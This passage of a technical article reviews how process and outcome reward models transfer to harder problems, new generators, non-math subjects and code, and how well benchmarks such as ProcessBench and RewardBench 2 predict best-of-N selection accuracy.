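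That advantage is smaller but remains. The verifier that writes out checks beat majority voting, and with about 5 solutions it matched an ordinary verifier, also trained on GSM8K, that used 32. It also beat the ordinary verifier at every difficulty level of MATH.

One example shows both the transfer and its limits. A sampled solution incorrectly simplified 3(x − 8)/2 − 1 to 3x/2 − 23/2, where the constant should be −13. The ordinary verifier gave this solution a score of 0.83. The written checks lowered the score to 0.44, which is correctly below 0.5, but only slightly. On the GSM8K problem about streaming services, the same method gave a wrong solution a score of 0.0015. These two cases are hand-picked, but lower confidence on unfamiliar problems would be expected.

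Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer to longer problems, using two kinds of word puzzle. They trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of five or six. Selecting among 32 answers raised accuracy from 5.0% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect selector would have achieved. A program wrote the verifier's training checks, so they contained no mistakes.

ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, gives another view of difficulty because it has four problem sets. GSM8K is the easiest, and the last two contain olympiad-level problems. These are F1 scores collected or measured by Fan and colleagues:

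| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| SCAN | 81.3 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| ThinkPRM | 65.3 | 64.0 | 53.9 | 52.9 |
| Reasoning model with TIPS | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 |

On GSM8K, SCAN scores 13 points higher than the PRM trained on human labels, but the two are level on Omni-MATH. A team that tested only on easy problems would miss that the advantage disappears on hard ones. The last two models in the table write out their reasoning, and their scores fall the least from left to right, by about 12 and 10 points. Some of this robustness must come from their base models, which could already reason at length. The same 4-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 59.4 on Omni-MATH with no training as a verifier, above every score-only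 PRM in the table.

### Solutions from another generator

A reward model usually learns from the solutions of one generator. PRM800K, for instance, contains solutions from a single model built on GPT-4. Other generators make different mistakes and lay out their work differently. A stronger generator also makes fewer obvious errors, so its wrong solutions may be harder to recognise.

Gan and colleagues tested reward models on six generators, none of which wrote the solutions in PRM800K. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, averaged over N from 8 to 128. The third column is for an ordinary PRM trained on step labels, and the fourth is for the same design with an answer label added at the last step.

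| Generator | Single answer | PRM, step labels | PRM, step and answer labels | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43.6% | 57.2% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 74.6% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 76.0% | 78.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 51.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% | 61.0% |

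Selection helps less with the stronger generators, which is partly unavoidable because they leave fewer errors to correct. A fairer measure is the net share of the generator's errors that selection removes,

$$\frac{S_N - S_1}{1 - S_1}.$$

For the three plain Qwen3 generators, from smallest to largest, the ordinary PRM removes 30%, 15% and 3% of the errors. Adding answer labels raises these shares to 38%, 22% and 18%, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM removes 41%, 27% and 15%. All three reward models do worse as the generator improves, and the ordinary PRM removes almost none of the errors made by the largest. Some of the decline may come from the problems, because a strong generator fails mainly on hard ones, for which 128 samples may not include a correct solution. The paper doesn't report coverage for these generators, so the size of this effect is unknown.

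The last row contains the earlier case in which the ordinary PRM did worse than a random pick, with a generator that corrects itself. Does a PRM need a way to represent corrections? Gan and colleagues checked by setting all the repair probabilities in their own model to zero. Best-of-N accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on average over the generators. Adding answer labels to the ordinary PRM, on the other hand, raised its accuracy on the self-correcting generator by 14 points without any repair mechanism. The missing labels therefore seem to matter more than the missing mechanism. (The variety of the added solutions may account for some of the gain.)

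Lee and colleagues trained reward models on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied them to four other generators, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The ORM that writes out its checks remained the most reliable of the four types of reward model. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to choose among candidates still selected well when the candidates came from a different distribution than in training.

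The shift is most severe when reinforcement learning trains a generator to raise its reward, because the generator's solutions keep moving further from those the reward model was trained on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that higher accuracy on familiar data did not necessarily make a reward model better for training a generator. Reward models that answered at once mostly produced better generators than those that reasoned first, though the smallest generator was an exception. This seems at odds with how well written checks transfer to harder problems. The paper's hypothesis is that the written reasoning may become unreliable as the generator changes, but the two kinds of reward model were also trained differently. Best-of-N never changes its generator, so a team can at least test the reward model on the solutions it will have to score.

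### From mathematics to law and biology

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subjects. They used up to 150 questions per subject and 16 solutions per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the accuracy of majority voting and how many points weighted voting added with two of the PRMs:

| Subject | Majority voting | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with PRM800K-trained Qwen PRM |
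|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6% | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Each subject has so few questions that a gain of 0.7 points amounts to one question, and the 4.8-point gain in mathematics to only about seven. The gains are in subjects that involve calculation and nearly vanish elsewhere, and this pattern is more convincing than any single subject's result.

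A mathematics PRM with a gain of zero in this table could still do considerably worse than majority voting if a team used it to pick one solution directly. If its scores in law were pure noise, for example, weighted voting would give about the same result as majority voting, but plain best-of-N would do no better than a single sample.

Zeng and colleagues then continued training a mathematics PRM on all 14 subjects. Their training set has 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions, with step labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They checked a small sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels, compared with around 80% for PRM800K. When the labelling prompt left out both the right answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement with the hand check on supposedly correct solutions fell from 83% to 7%. Labelling steps in law this way therefore requires questions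 with known answers.

In law, the resulting PRM improved on majority voting by 7.9 points, or about 11 questions. The abstract lists a gain of 1.3 points for the Qwen PRM, but the 16-sample comparison lists 0.35 for that model and 1.31 for Math-Shepherd. The abstract's figure may be for a different number of samples, or one of the figures may be in the wrong place. Either way, training on several subjects helped. But the test questions came from the same benchmark as the training questions, and the same generator wrote the solutions, so this is evidence about new questions in known subjects.

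Lee and colleagues also tested on separate exams in graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), medicine (MedQA) and law (LEXam). The ORM that writes checks improved selection in every subject they tested. The PRM that writes checks was not competitive on these exams or on MMLU-Pro.

Some tasks don't divide neatly into right and wrong steps. Fan and colleagues tested their method on agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. Their 4-billion-parameter reasoning model located the first error in 43.7% of cases before training and 49.1% after. They point out that agents often fail because they leave out an action or gather too little evidence, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

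### Code

For code, running the program is an alternative to using a reward model. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with eight solutions per problem. Unit tests written by the generator selected a correct solution 43.6% of the time, compared with 41.3% for their own reward model, trained on code, and 37.7% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model. Scoring with the code-trained model took about a tenth as long as writing and running the tests.

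Training on code doesn't guarantee an advantage. AceCodeRM-7B, an earlier code-trained model, did slightly worse than the general Skywork model on average over four benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues attribute their better result to cleaner labels. They count a program as correct only if it passes every test, whereas programs that passed more than 80% of tests counted as correct in AceCodeRM's training data. When they lowered their own threshold to 70%, best-of-8 accuracy fell by half a point.

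Selection with the code-specific reward model improved on a single answer in all five programming languages tested, by between 1.2 points in JavaScript and 8.0 in Java. The general model did nearly as well, with a difference of at most about three problems out of 164. The ability to judge programs therefore seems to carry over between languages, but the evidence doesn't show that code-specific training is the reason.

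Selectors may transfer better from mathematics to code than the reverse. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* trained selectors on each subject and found this pattern.

### Does ProcessBench predict best-of-N accuracy?

Testing a reward model by best-of-N requires many solutions to every problem, so developers often rely on a benchmark with a fixed set of solutions. In the results for nine of Fan and colleagues' reward models, the correlation between ProcessBench F1 and best-of-8 accuracy is about 0.9, so ProcessBench ranks these models fairly well. However, a 10-point increase in F1 corresponds to an increase of only about 1.3 points in best-of-8 accuracy.

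The correlation is high partly because the F1 scores range from 27 to 85. Among the four PRMs that differed in the source of their step labels, with F1 scores from 29 to 57, the correlation was only about 0.3. In the ablation by Gan and colleagues, training on step labels alone gave a better F1 than training on answer labels alone, but a lower best-of-N accuracy. ProcessBench can identify a poor reward model, but it is a weak guide for choosing between two decent ones.

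One reason is that ProcessBench penalises a PRM for accepting a right answer with wrong reasoning, while best-of-N rewards it. Suppose that 5% of a generator's solutions are sound, 15% reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and 80% are wrong. A strict PRM accepts only sound solutions and picks at random if there are none. A lenient one accepts anything with the right answer. With eight samples:

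| PRM | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 44% | 34% |
| Lenient | 83% | 21% |

The lenient PRM scores almost twice as high on best-of-8 accuracy, although it selects solutions with sound reasoning less often. The proportions are invented and rather extreme, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. Sound reasoning matters most when people will read the solution or rely on its argument, as with a proof or a medical explanation.

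### RewardBench 2 and large N

RewardBench 2 tests reward models on mathematics and other subjects. For most of its questions, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and it gets a point if the good answer scores highest. This is much like best-of-4 with exactly one correct sample, so the benchmark score should help predict how well a reward model selects from a few answers.

It says less about selection from thousands. The table applies this format to three invented reward models with Gaussian scores, in which correct answers have a spread of 1:

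| Gap between means | Spread of wrong answers | Good answer first among four | Accuracy at very large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% | Rises towards 100% |
| 0.76 | 1 | 48% | Rises towards 100% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 48% | Falls towards 0% |

The last two models get the same score on the four-answer test, but with more samples, one keeps improving and the other eventually picks a wrong answer almost every time. The test doesn't detect this difference because four answers per question rarely include the one wrong answer in 10,000 that a reward model rates far too highly. Yano and colleagues found that accuracy fell as N increased, even for reward models near the top of a leaderboard.

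*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every possible pair of answers correctly is optimal for best-of-N, whatever the generator and whatever N. An accuracy of 95% on a sample of pairs gives no such guarantee, because the other 5% may include the answers with the highest scores. The same paper shows that in reinforcement learning, even a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one.

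Zhu and colleagues provide a direct comparison for RM-Bench, a similar benchmark covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. The last column is average accuracy on four sets of programming problems:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | Best-of-8 on code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler-8B | 84.1 | 44.2% |
| CodeScaler-4B | 82.9 | 39.8% |
| Skywork, 8B | 81.5 | 41.2% |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 78.8 | 38.2% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 72.2 | 40.5% |

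The same model ranks first in both columns, but the order below it differs. AceCodeRM-7B is last on RM-Bench by more than 6 points but third in selection, ahead of two models with much higher RM-Bench scores. The differences in selection are small, and another table in the same paper gives CodeScaler-8B an average of 42.9% instead of 44.2%, so the order below first place is uncertain. RM-Bench also averages over subjects unrelated to programming. A team choosing a reward model for code would learn more from testing models on a few hundred of its own problems, with solutions from its own generator and at the N it plans to use.
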